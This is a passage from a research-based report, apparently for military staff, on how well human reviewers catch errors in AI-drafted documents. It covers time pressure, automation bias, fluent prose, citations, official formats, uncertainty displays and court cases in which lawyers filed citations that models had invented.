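Later work by Wolfe's group traced most of the effect to a change in people's willingness to say that they had found something. When targets are rare, searchers miss more of them but also raise fewer false alarms. A reviewer's detection rate can therefore fall sharply even if their underlying skill, measured by d′, stays the same. The reviewer in the earlier example catches 60% of errors and wrongly flags 10.5% of true statements, for a d′ of about 1.5. If the same reviewer flags only 2% of true statements after weeks of nearly clean drafts, and d′ is still 1.5, the detection rate has fallen to about 29%.

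Laboratories and headquarters also differ in ways other than prevalence, and some of these differences may have the opposite effect. Nobody in these simulations could harm a real patient, and people may take more care when the consequences are real. An answer key can also be wrong. Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections that researchers use as a standard of comparison, and found at least one material discrepancy with the consultation transcript in every note. Unless experimenters clean their material first, as Shen and colleagues did, some of the false alarms they count will be real errors that participants caught.

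A few studies have looked at errors that nobody planted. The 50 emergency department drafts contained one fabrication, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who edited that draft removed it, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. That is encouraging for a rare error, but it is a single, fairly conspicuous case. *For the record* cites a larger improvement in notes produced by speech recognition, with human review cutting clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Errors were common in those notes, and a misheard word often makes a sentence nonsensical.

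*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* is less reassuring. Residents edited two summaries of the same hospital stay, one written by a model and one by a physician, and senior doctors then compared the edited versions. The model's summaries needed less editing, and the senior doctors rated the edited versions equal in overall quality. But they judged that the model's versions still contained somewhat more fabrications, most of them minor. They attributed many of these to awkward wording and to events in the wrong order, and putting events in the wrong order would matter a good deal in an operations order.

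## Does time pressure make reviewers miss more?

In most experiments, time limits made people somewhat worse at telling true statements from false ones, or more likely to follow a machine's wrong advice. A few found no such effect, and in some cases people under pressure relied on the machine less. The participants judged headlines, puzzles, luggage X-rays and tissue samples, so the results apply to staff drafts only by analogy.

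### Four ways that haste can change a review

The reviewer in the earlier example catches 60% of the false statements in a document and wrongly flags 10.5% of the true ones. Time pressure could affect the reviewer in several ways, each of which would change these two rates differently.

Time pressure can reduce the number of statements a reviewer checks. If the reviewer gets only halfway through before the document is due, they catch 30% of the errors and wrongly flag about 5% of the true statements. Over the whole document, d′ falls from 1.5 to about 1.1, even though the reviewer judges the pages they read as well as before. Most of the missed errors will be in the unread half, so it helps to check important details, such as attack timings, before minor ones, such as mail.

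When reviewers check plausibility instead of sources, they catch fewer errors, especially those that fit the expected pattern, such as the invented Phase Line Oak. They may also flag more true statements, because they have no time to open the source that would confirm a surprising one. Sensitivity (d′) can fall sharply. Suppose source checks catch 90% of errors and wrongly flag 2% of true statements, while plausibility checks catch 40% and wrongly flag 10%. Then d′ drops from 3.3 to 1.0.

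Time pressure may change how doubtful a line must seem before a reviewer flags it. Each flag takes time and may lead to an awkward conversation with the plans officer, so a hurried reviewer has good reason to let a doubtful line go. The hit rate and false-alarm rate then both fall, while d′, the reviewer's ability to tell errors from correct lines, stays the same. A nervous reviewer who queries everything would raise both rates.

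Tired or distracted reviewers can read a line without taking it in, for example when somebody interrupts to ask about fuel. They miss errors and sometimes misread true statements, so detection falls and false alarms stay level or rise. Fatigue should also make the same reviewer do worse in the twelfth hour of a shift than in the first, even with the same number of minutes per page.

### Judging short texts against the clock

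In *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips (2026) sent 110 students at the University of Konstanz three short news items a day for two weeks. The items came live from the BBC or the German news service Tagesschau. GPT-4 rewrote some of them faithfully and added false content to others. On randomly chosen occasions, the item disappeared after seven seconds. The students then rated its accuracy from 1 to 5, with no time limit.

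The students rated false items 1.09 points lower than true ones without the time limit and 0.82 points lower with it, so the gap shrank by about a quarter. Ratings of false items rose by about 0.2 points, while ratings of true items hardly changed. The reduction in the gap is about as large as the gain from a warning in Nahar's experiment.

Forgetting may explain some of that loss. Students with the time limit had to answer from memory, while those without it could still see the item on the screen beside the questions. A reviewer normally keeps the draft in front of them.

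In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022) asked 760 Americans to judge whether 32 headlines, half of them false, were true. Each headline stayed in view while participants judged it, and about half of the participants had only six seconds for each. Accuracy was 72.7% without the limit and 69.6% with it. The ability to tell true from false, on roughly the same scale as d′, was 1.44 without the limit and 1.17 with it. The time limit seems to have made people's judgment worse, but it did not measurably change their tendency to call headlines true or false.

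If the reviewer in the example lost the same amount of d′, they would catch about 55% of errors instead of 60%, and wrongly flag about 13% of true statements instead of 10.5%. This loss is small, but the time pressure was also mild. People in a pilot with no time limit took a median of 6.9 seconds.

Sultan and colleagues also describe an experiment by Bago and colleagues, in which people had seven seconds to judge a headline while doing a distracting mental task. When the same people could take their time to reconsider, they became more accurate, mainly because they believed fewer false headlines. The experiment combined time pressure with distraction, as a command post does, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Shevchenko's students also reported noise and distractions around them, but the researchers found no clear sign that these made false items more believable.

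All these participants judged a short text by how plausible it seemed, without checking sources. The experiments therefore compare hurried plausibility checks with unhurried ones. They don't measure the effect of skipping source checks altogether for lack of time, which could easily cause reviewers to miss many more errors.

### When the machine has already answered

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) gave participants puzzles that contained everything they needed to work out the answer. Participants prescribed medicines to sick aliens by applying a list of rules to their symptoms. An AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants saw a timer count down 60 seconds for each puzzle, though they could keep working after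 it reached zero.

In an experiment with 316 people, those who saw the AI's answer first accepted 41% of its wrong or second-best recommendations without a timer and 59% with one. They also worked faster than the timer required, averaging 41 seconds instead of 76.

Their accuracy scores barely showed the difference, at 77% without the timer and 74% with it, presumably because hurried people accepted more of the good advice as well. People who worked without AI scored 66% without the timer and 51% with it. So the AI helped most when time was short, which was also when its errors got through most easily. A headquarters that looked only at the overall quality of its documents might not notice the extra errors. (The researchers didn't report how often people rejected the best recommendations, so the timer may have made people readier to agree, worse at spotting bad advice, or both.)

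Swaroop and colleagues had first tried a different design, in which 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer. People accepted bad advice 51% of the time without the timer and 56% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference may have been small because people who had worked against the timer kept hurrying after it was gone. If military staff behave the same way, they could keep hurrying after a busy week ends, though a few minutes of an online game are weak evidence for that.

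Results for experts were more mixed. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. Half of the images had a 10-second countdown. Wrong AI advice led the experts to change a correct judgment in 19 of 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it.

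When that happened under the countdown, however, the experts' estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points instead of 19. Across all the images, an index of reliance on the AI, where 1 means fully adopting its estimate, rose from 0.49 to 0.55. There were so few overturned judgments that the experiment could have missed a moderate change in their number. Some may also have been ordinary inconsistency between two estimates made two weeks apart. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, a later analysis of the same data, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) found that the more experienced experts relied less on the AI.

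Rosbach and colleagues also point out that pathologists' real time pressure comes from the number of specimens waiting, not from a countdown. Staff officers face similar pressure. An officer with eleven documents to clear by 0500 can decide which to read properly, but participants in these experiments did not have that choice.

Other studies found effects in opposite directions. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Tatasciore and Loft in which people who assigned uncrewed vehicles to missions caught fewer of an automated adviser's errors when they had 12 seconds instead of 25. But *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes earlier work in which pressure helped. People with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse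 than the aid would have done alone. Under pressure they followed it and did at least as well as the aid. In the terms used here, time pressure reduced their false alarms.

Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues tested people matching missiles to missions, a task closer to staff work. Under time pressure, participants used the automation more often, but their problem-solving strategies did not change significantly.

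Researchers cite the same study for seemingly opposite conclusions. Rieger and Manzey (2022), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to screen X-rays of luggage. Rosbach and colleagues cite it as evidence that people rely less on automation when time is short, while Salatino and colleagues stress that participants agreed with many wrong recommendations. Both descriptions could be accurate, since people can follow less advice overall and still accept many wrong recommendations.

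People in a hurry may tend to keep whichever answer is already in place, which would explain many of these results. When Swaroop's participants saw the AI's answer first, the timer made them accept more bad advice. Swaroop and colleagues also describe an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which people answered first and then saw the AI's recommendation. Giving them less time to revise their answers usually reduced their reliance on the AI, perhaps because keeping their own answer took no effort. In a drafted order or summary, the model's text is already in place and only changing it takes work, so I would expect hurried reviewers to leave more of it unchanged.

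### Evidence from cadets and officers

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the largest national security experiment, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from either a human or an AI adviser. People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most inclined to over-rely on it, and the tendency leveled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn offered no hypothesis about time limits because they considered the effect well established, but the mixed results above hardly support that view.

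A follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets and 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public and better at judging when to trust the algorithm.

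Military education may be the reason, as the researchers suggest, but the two groups also differed in other ways. The cadets were at an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. The cadets also took part in May 2025, at least two years after the public, and many people learned a lot about AI's mistakes in that time.

Kahn and colleagues also warn that reviewers can reject a correct report, which can do as much harm as accepting a false one. In their account of the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

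Salatino and colleagues tested 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy. The participants played drone operators and had either 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack, with or without an AI's recommendation. The share of attacks depended on the scenario, and the researchers reported no effect of the time limit or the AI.

Participants felt slightly less responsible for their decisions with AI than without it, with average ratings of 69 and 75 on a scale from −100 to 100. Ratings were also slightly lower when they had 4 seconds than when they had 15. The researchers take this as support for the idea that time pressure leads to over-reliance on AI, but there was no sign of this in the attack decisions. With only 36 people, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. It also didn't measure how often participants caught a wrong recommendation.

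Participants in these military experiments made quick choices between a few options, with no paragraphs to read or sources to open, and nobody's life depended on their answers. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, so it provides little evidence about how people perform on the third night of an operation. Fatigue is a gap in the wider research too. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2011), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss*, remarked that researchers had paid little attention to the condition of the people who use such aids.

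### Does faster drafting leave more time to check?

A supporter of these tools could argue that the model relieves time pressure, because if it writes the draft in minutes, staff can spend the hours saved on review. This is reasonable if the workload stays fixed.

Suppose an analyst has six hours to produce a summary with 100 factual statements. Reading and writing by hand takes five hours, which leaves one hour for checking. If a model drafts the summary in half an hour, the analyst has five and a half hours left, which is enough to check every statement against its source at three minutes each.

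Suppose the headquarters sees how fast the drafts arrive and asks for three summaries in the same six hours. Drafting takes an hour and a half, which leaves the analyst time to check 90 of the 300 statements, or 30%. With six summaries, the analyst can check only 10%. If 5% of statements are false and checking a statement against its source always catches an error, no errors get through with one summary, about 10 with three, and 27 with six. An earlier deadline also reduces checking, since an analyst who has two hours for a single summary can check only 30% of it.

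The headquarters may also use the savings to reduce staff. Kahn and colleagues cite the 18th Airborne Corps, which used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. A cell that small has far fewer people available to check the results. If 20 people each worked a 12-hour shift and together handled 1,000 targets, they would have about 14 minutes of one person's time for all the work on each target, including checking.

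So the argument holds if the number of products and the deadline stay the same and the person whose time the model saved spends it on checking. Even then, the example overstates the model's benefit, because some of the five hours saved would have gone to learning what the reports said. An analyst who writes a summary by hand reads all forty reports and may notice when a sentence contradicts one of them.

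People may also fail to use the extra time well. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people seven documents of varying reliability about a polluted town. Participants had 10 or 30 minutes to decide whether the town should accept a company's settlement offer and explain their reasons in an essay. Some could consult a chatbot that had all the documents, either the whole time or only during the first or last third. The essays earned points for valid arguments, references to documents and judgments of their trustworthiness, and lost points for fabrications and other faults.

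| Access to the chatbot | Average score, 10 minutes | Average score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

The extra 20 minutes raised scores by at least three points for people who began on their own, but by only about one point for those who had the chatbot from the start. When they had more time, the early chatbot users looked at barely any more documents while writing, and they added almost no arguments that the chatbot had not given them. With 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot throughout correctly judged the trustworthiness of 34% of the documents, compared with 44% for people who never had it.

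Zhi and colleagues did not test whether people catch fabrications, and the chatbot never misrepresented a document in their trials. The differences between essay scores at 30 minutes were too small to be statistically reliable individually, although the overall pattern was clear. The result is still a problem for the freed-time argument, because early chatbot users had time to consult the sources but mostly didn't. A headquarters could not find this out by asking them, since people's ratings of their own critical thinking hardly differed between the groups.

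An officer who writes down a view before opening the model's summary may also cope better with time pressure. In Rieger and Manzey's experiments, the aid reduced the harm from time pressure only when its advice came after the person's own assessment. Swaroop's hurried participants accepted 44% of bad recommendations when they answered first and 59% when they saw the AI's answer first. Answering first took them longer, at 55 seconds per puzzle instead of 41.

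That extra time is hard to find when the deadline is very close. When people in Zhi's experiment had only 10 minutes, those who worked alone first and got the chatbot late wrote the worst essays, and many said they couldn't use the chatbot effectively. A brigade with eight hours probably has time for an unaided first assessment of a few key questions. A company commander with an hour to plan may have to start from the draft and check only the few lines where an error could get someone killed.

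## Why do fluent prose and official formats discourage checking?

Most reviewers who have time to check only a few lines choose the ones that look doubtful. Few lines in a model's draft look doubtful, because the sentences are clear, the tone is sure, the details are exact and the headings are in the right places. Readers have long taken these features as signs of a careful writer, which was reasonable when people did the writing.

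### What polish used to cost

Before language models, writing a polished report took work. An analyst who could write a clear paragraph about an enemy battalion had usually understood the reports about it. A grid reference had to come from a map or a sensor, and a report number from an actual report. A long explanation took longer to write than a short one. An analyst who wrote that the battalion "has crossed the river" instead of "may have crossed" would look foolish if it was still on the west bank.

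Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, explain the change with costly signaling theory, an idea from economics and biology. People can trust a signal only if it is too hard to fake, and a language model lets anyone produce polished prose with almost no effort.

Suppose half of all drafts rest on careful research, and 80% of the careful drafts read well, compared with 20% of the careless ones. A draft that reads well then has an 80% chance of being careful. Now suppose a model polishes every draft, so that 99% of both kinds read well. The chance drops to 50%, and good prose no longer helps the reader tell careful drafts from careless ones. But an officer who has read human drafts for twenty years may still take good prose as a sign of careful research.

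Language models sound confident partly because of their training. Developers train them on people's ratings of their answers, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) cites evidence that raters often prefer confident-sounding answers, whether or not they are correct. Readers also interpret plain statements without words like "perhaps" as confident. Military writing consists largely of short, plain statements, so a model that imitates it will sound sure of nearly everything.

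### Martell's warning

According to VentureBeat, Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023, "We as humans, I believe, are duped by fluency." He asked how easily anyone could pick out the hallucinations in 30 paragraphs of generated text. He added that people often use a model because they are not experts in the subject, which makes its mistakes harder to recognize. For a soldier asking how to set up new equipment, he wanted answers that were 99.999% correct. At that rate, about one in a thousand documents with 100 statements each would contain an error.

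Later experiments support the worry, though few isolate fluency as the cause. Zhang and colleagues tested 81 people who, with no other help, rated fluent fabrications 6.28 on average and true text 5.78. The difference could easily be chance, so these readers showed no sign that they could tell the two apart. But the comparison didn't include a clumsily written fabrication, which they might have believed just as readily.

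A 1999 experiment by Reber and Schwarz, which Zhang and colleagues cite, provides better evidence that ease of reading matters. Participants saw statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colors that were easier or harder to read against the background. They were somewhat more likely to call a statement true when it was easier to read.

Readable text can also distract people from what is missing, even when they can see the source. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 306 people saw a source text beside an AI translation. Some translations were easy to read, and others stayed closer to the source. People rated the faithful translations higher when the source was a simple story, but showed no reliable preference when it was difficult literary or philosophical prose. They gave a single rating for overall quality and were not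 looking for errors, so a reviewer with a checklist might do better. Still, a division order with a dozen annexes is more like the difficult prose than the simple stories.

Confident wording has a more direct effect. In the 2025 study *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, bilingual speakers decided whether to rely on a model's answers to 60 very hard geography questions. They relied on strongly worded answers 55% to 79% of the time, depending on the language. GPT-4o, an older model, was sometimes wrong when it used such wording on another set of questions. The researchers multiplied that error rate by the reliance rate and estimated that people would rely on a wrong answer in roughly 7% to 12% of cases where the model used strong wording.

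Precise detail probably discourages checking in a similar way. An eight-digit grid reference looks as if somebody measured it, but a model can produce one as easily as it can write "near the river". None of these experiments varied precision on its own, however.

### Longer explanations

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was right from its explanation alone. The researchers also calculated the model's internal confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the model's internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. People's estimates were higher for the right one only about 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

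The researchers then varied the length of the answers from question to question. Some answers were a bare statement of about nine words, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", and others included a long explanation, typically 64 to 115 words depending on the model. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their score on that task was 54% with long explanations and 57% with the bare statement.

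Most participants had no expertise in the subjects, and the models are now old. An intelligence officer who reads about their own sector should do better than 60%. But a long justification could still raise the officer's confidence without giving them anything they can check.

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied error detection directly. They asked 24 professionals from fields such as finance, health care and public administration to judge whether GPT-5's answers to 15 reasoning problems were correct. The answers ran from 42 to 150 words. In seven of them, the researchers had changed the final conclusion but left the reasoning before it intact.

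| Length of answer | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% | 28% | about −0.1 |
| Medium | 54% | 19% | about 1.0 |
| Long | 31% | 20% | about 0.3 |

The d′ values are calculated from the two rates beside them. Participants did no better than chance with short answers and did best with medium ones. This fits the idea that an answer must contain enough reasoning for a reader to find a contradiction, but not so much that the reader loses track of it.

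However, the peak may not be real. The seven wrong answers were spread over three lengths, so there were only two or three at each, and the different lengths came from different problems. A couple of easy-to-spot errors among the medium-length answers could have produced the whole pattern. The result is too weak to justify a word limit for staff summaries.

The participants' comments may be more useful to a headquarters. Some noticed that the conclusion contradicted steps that seemed fine, but people often deferred to the conclusion anyway. The equivalent in an intelligence summary is a bottom line that does not follow from the paragraphs beneath it. A reviewer can catch that without opening any sources.

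### Citations that nobody opens

A citation makes a source check possible. It can also make readers feel that somebody has already done one.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment conducted with funding from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The researchers invited 303 people to ask ChatGPT ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got relevant links, while others got links the researchers took at random from answers to earlier participants' questions.

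People trusted answers with citations more, even when the links were random, though relevant links raised trust further. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. Participants checked citations on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or about 10%. A check meant only holding the mouse over the citation number to see the web address. When people checked random citations, they trusted the answer no more than an answer without citations. Even a glance at the address may therefore remove the false reassurance, although people who were already suspicious were probably the most likely to look.

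Even the relevant links were not the sources of the answers, because the researchers found them with a web search after ChatGPT had written its text. A model can likewise cite a real report on the right subject that does not contain the claim. Sohn, Hong and Park, in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, cite a finding that about a quarter of ChatGPT's citations fail to support the answer. A reviewer who only confirms that the cited report exists would catch the invented "Intelligence Report 0417" but miss this kind of error.

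Text can also sound sourced without citing anything. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 368,644 exchanges from real chatbot conversations. About 32% of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% included a web address. The software that identified these appeals was right only about two thirds of the time, so the true ratio of answers with such appeals to answers with a web address is probably nearer 16 to 1 than 24 to 1. The saved conversations may also be missing some links that users could see. In a staff product, the equivalent phrase is "intelligence indicates", and a reviewer who sees it should always ask for the report number.

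### The look of an official report

A military reader gets further cues from the page. An intelligence report has a classification at the top and bottom and usually before each paragraph. It also has a date and time, a line on the source, and set phrases for probability, and each of these elements has a specific meaning.

A report's classification shows how much damage disclosure could do and restricts who may read it. It does not show whether the report is accurate, since a false rumor can be top secret if releasing it would expose the agent who passed it on.

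The source line shows where the information came from. NATO forces often add a letter for the source's reliability and a number for the information's credibility, so "B2" means a usually reliable source and a probably true report. The code is useful only if someone who knew the source assigned it.

Estimative language expresses how probable a judgment is. In US intelligence reports, "likely" means a probability of 55% to 80% and "almost certainly" means 95% to 99%. An analyst who writes "likely" should have weighed the evidence, but a model may write it because such reports usually contain the word. The word also expresses uncertainty about the enemy rather than about the draft, so "The battalion will likely cross tonight" doesn't help a reader decide whether the model invented the battalion.

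A report's official format suggests that it went through the usual steps, including another person's review. An empty field used to be a useful warning that somebody lacked the information or had skipped a step, but a model can fill in every field, so that warning may no longer appear.

The closest experiments suggest that official layouts make readers more critical. In *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) presented the same information to 1,222 people as an encyclopedia page, a chatbot's typed reply or a voice assistant's speech. Half of the passages contained mistakes, such as advice to make loud noises on meeting a wolf so that it would not notice you.

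In both experiments, people were worse at telling accurate passages from flawed ones when they heard them from the voice assistant than when they read them on the encyclopedia page. They were also worse with the typed chat than with the page, though in the first experiment that difference could have been chance. People believed the voice assistant more than the page even though the assistant was harder to follow, so ease of understanding can't be the whole explanation. The researchers suspect that people give a conversational machine some of the trust they give a human speaker.

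Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, found a similar pattern among 405 people in Poland. On a five-point credibility scale, false health claims averaged 2.17 when presented as an online article, 2.56 as a ChatGPT conversation and 2.83 as a forum post. True claims scored about the same in every format. People who often used language models were no less inclined to believe the false claims in the chat format.

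These experiments compared formal pages with conversations, not a military template with the same words in plain type. Their participants also had not spent a career learning that a certain layout means a finished product. Official formatting may still make an officer check less carefully, but the experiments don't show it. The report on the Chinese ship, which an analyst used AI to put into the standard format, is only an illustration, because nobody has established that its layout influenced any reader.

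In the abstract of his DEF CON talk, *Shall we play a game?*, Martell recalled how a simulation in 1979 led NORAD, the command that watches for missile attacks on North America, to believe that a full-scale Soviet attack was under way. The simulated attack appeared on the same screens that would have shown a real one. Officers could tell that the alarm was false only by going directly to the radars and satellites, which the simulation had not reached and which had detected no missiles.

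### Asking the model to express doubt

One possible remedy for misleadingly confident wording is to have the model say when it is unsure. Steyvers and colleagues found some support for this in cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" when that confidence was low. In those cases, people estimated the model's accuracy more closely and were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. But the researchers selected these cases afterwards and did not test a system that adjusted its own wording. When participants had to answer the questions themselves, they did no better.

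Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested ways of displaying a model's uncertainty. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could open the model's links or search the web. Each of four groups saw a different display: no uncertainty information, a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or uncertain words highlighted in red.

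None of the displays improved accuracy, which was 66% without them and 62% to 65% with them. Highlighted words made people agree with the model slightly more often, up from 67% to 73%. When each step had a score, people opened a link for 32% of answers, down from 56%. They seem to have relied on the scores instead of checking, which is the opposite of what a headquarters would want.

Confidence scores may also be of little help. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) distinguishes knowing how often a model is wrong from knowing which answers are wrong. Suppose a model gives each of 100 statements a 95% chance of being true, and five are false. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but the scores don't help a reviewer with time for ten source checks choose which statements to check.

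Expressing doubt is more useful if it leads readers to check the source. In the pilot study by Sohn and colleagues, adding "I'm not sure" to answers raised the share whose source people opened from 30% to 70%. It also reduced acceptance of answers with an unrelated citation from 60% to 50%, but acceptance of well-sourced answers fell too, from 63% to 57%. Only six people took part, so a larger trial could produce very different numbers.

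An intelligence report would need to mark the model's uncertainty separately from the text, for example in a margin note. If "possibly" appeared in the text, a reader could not tell whether it expressed the analyst's uncertainty about the enemy or the model's uncertainty about its sources.

### Labels, draft markings and plain type

A different weakness of labels such as "AI-generated" is that they apply to true and false statements alike. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments by Altay and Gilardi in which such labels made people rate headlines as less accurate, even headlines that were true or written by a person. Zhang and colleagues also cite work by Spearing and colleagues in which warnings lowered people's general trust in an AI system but did not stop them from relying on particular misleading articles.

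The distrust isn't universal. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reports that readers gave research abstracts higher ratings for trust and quality when they knew how much a model had been involved. A commander therefore can't count on a label to make staff more careful. The warning in Nahar's experiment helped readers, but only slightly.

Labels also become less useful as AI use spreads. The defense official who told a team to run every product through AI at least once would have to label everything the team produced. Readers could not use the label to decide which document needed more care, and would probably stop noticing it. Marking the sentences that a model wrote and nobody has checked would help readers more, but somebody has to keep those marks accurate as the text changes.

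A "DRAFT" watermark is easy to add and shows that nobody has approved the document yet, but it may not slow anyone down. Subordinate units often start planning from drafts because waiting would use up their share of the planning time, so they are already used to acting on pages marked this way.

Another option is to keep a model's text in plain type, without the official template, until someone has verified it. The finished layout would then require effort again and regain some of its value as a signal. The plain text should not appear in a chat window, however, given how readers judged false claims in that format.

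The closest test of this idea used a display that Zhang and colleagues built to show readers how much of a text had verified support. With it, people rated true text 4.15 points higher than fabrications, but the researchers had set the display by hand so that it was always right. A mark of verification can therefore help readers a lot if the text has actually been checked. When the researchers ran their scoring software on 200 answers, it separated hallucinations from sound answers hardly better than chance.

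If a headquarters kept each document in plain type until every statement had been checked, a summary with 100 statements would stay in plain type for the five hours that checking takes, and a staff in a hurry would soon treat plain type as normal. The headquarters could instead mark only the statements that someone has compared with a source. Checking five key judgments would take about 15 minutes, and readers would know that nobody had checked the other 95 statements.

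## What do the sanctioned-lawyer cases show about professional review?

Hundreds of lawyers have signed court papers citing cases that a language model made up. Judges have published the facts of many of these failures, and their accounts are probably the largest public record of fabrications that got past a named professional who formally approved the document and was answerable for it.

The record exists because legal citations are easy to check. Each gives a case name, a volume and a page, which anyone with access to a legal database can look up in a few minutes. The opposing lawyer has good reason to look, because a fake case discredits the other side. When a judge confirms that a case is fake, the court often issues a public order explaining how it got into the document, sometimes after the lawyers have testified under oath. These orders are better evidence than experiments of why a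 particular signer never checked the citations, though experiments are better for measuring how often reviewers miss errors.

### Charlotin's count

*AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by Damien Charlotin, lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on material a model invented. Charlotin excludes cases that rest only on an opponent's accusation, though he makes an exception for some decisions where nobody confirmed the alleged use of AI. He does not try to count every fake citation or every use of AI in court.

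The database had 212 cases on July 16, 2025, when Jones (2025) shared it with a system safety mailing list in *AI Hallucination Cases*. By October 10, 2026, it had 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal data company that analyzed the downloaded data.

Most of the American cases, 885 of them, involved people representing themselves, so they aren't about professional review. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, quoted in Willison (2025), points out that such people depend on free or cheap AI tools because they can't afford a lawyer. Another 587 cases involved lawyers. Vaquill counts 4 of these in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to mid-October.

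Courts usually don't establish which tool a lawyer used. Only 117 of the 587 entries name one, and about half of those mention ChatGPT. Some 30 to 40 name products sold to lawyers, so using a specialist tool doesn't guarantee accurate output. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 study in which such research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

### Who drafted, who signed and who checked

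The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's suit against an airline over a knee injury. Steven Schwartz researched and wrote a brief for the passenger, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it because Schwartz was not admitted to that federal court. In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, Judge P. Kevin Castel (2023) found that LoDuca, who trusted his colleague of more than 25 years, had read the brief for style and grammar without opening any of the cases. Schwartz's firm had a research subscription with only limited access to federal cases, and he relied on ChatGPT, which he took for a kind of "super search engine".

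The lawyers had time to check, since the court had given them an extra month. Schwartz confirmed two of the cases on his usual research service. He couldn't find another, *Varghese*, but he testified that it never occurred to him that ChatGPT could have made it up.

Avianca's lawyers then reported that they could not locate seven of the cases. LoDuca forwarded their brief to Schwartz without reading it, and the pair later gave the court "copies" of decisions that ChatGPT had also written. Castel imposed a single $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm jointly. (The English judgment in the next case misreports this as $5,000 each, so careful human summaries contain errors too.)

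*Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (Dame Victoria Sharp, 2025) concerned a claim for temporary housing. Sarah Forey, a barrister still in training, wrote and signed the legal grounds, which cited five cases that did not exist. She also wrote that the law requires a council to provide housing during a review, when the wording of the statute is that it "may". Changing a permission into a requirement would matter just as much in a military order.

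Haringey Law Centre, an overstretched charity, had hired Forey for the case. Its solicitor, Victor Amadigwe, did not check barristers' citations, and it had not occurred to him that one would rely on a case that did not exist. Forey said she was extremely busy and that nobody checked her written work, but her chambers disputed her account of her supervision.

The council's solicitor could not find the cases and asked about them. Forey did not produce copies, but a month later she drafted a reply that called the problem "cosmetic errors". Amadigwe approved it after asking for "me" and "I" to be changed to "we". A judge ordered Forey and the law centre to pay £2,000 each, and the courts referred her and Amadigwe to their regulators. Forey denied using AI. Sharp's court said that either she had deliberately included fake cases, or she had used AI and her denial was untrue.

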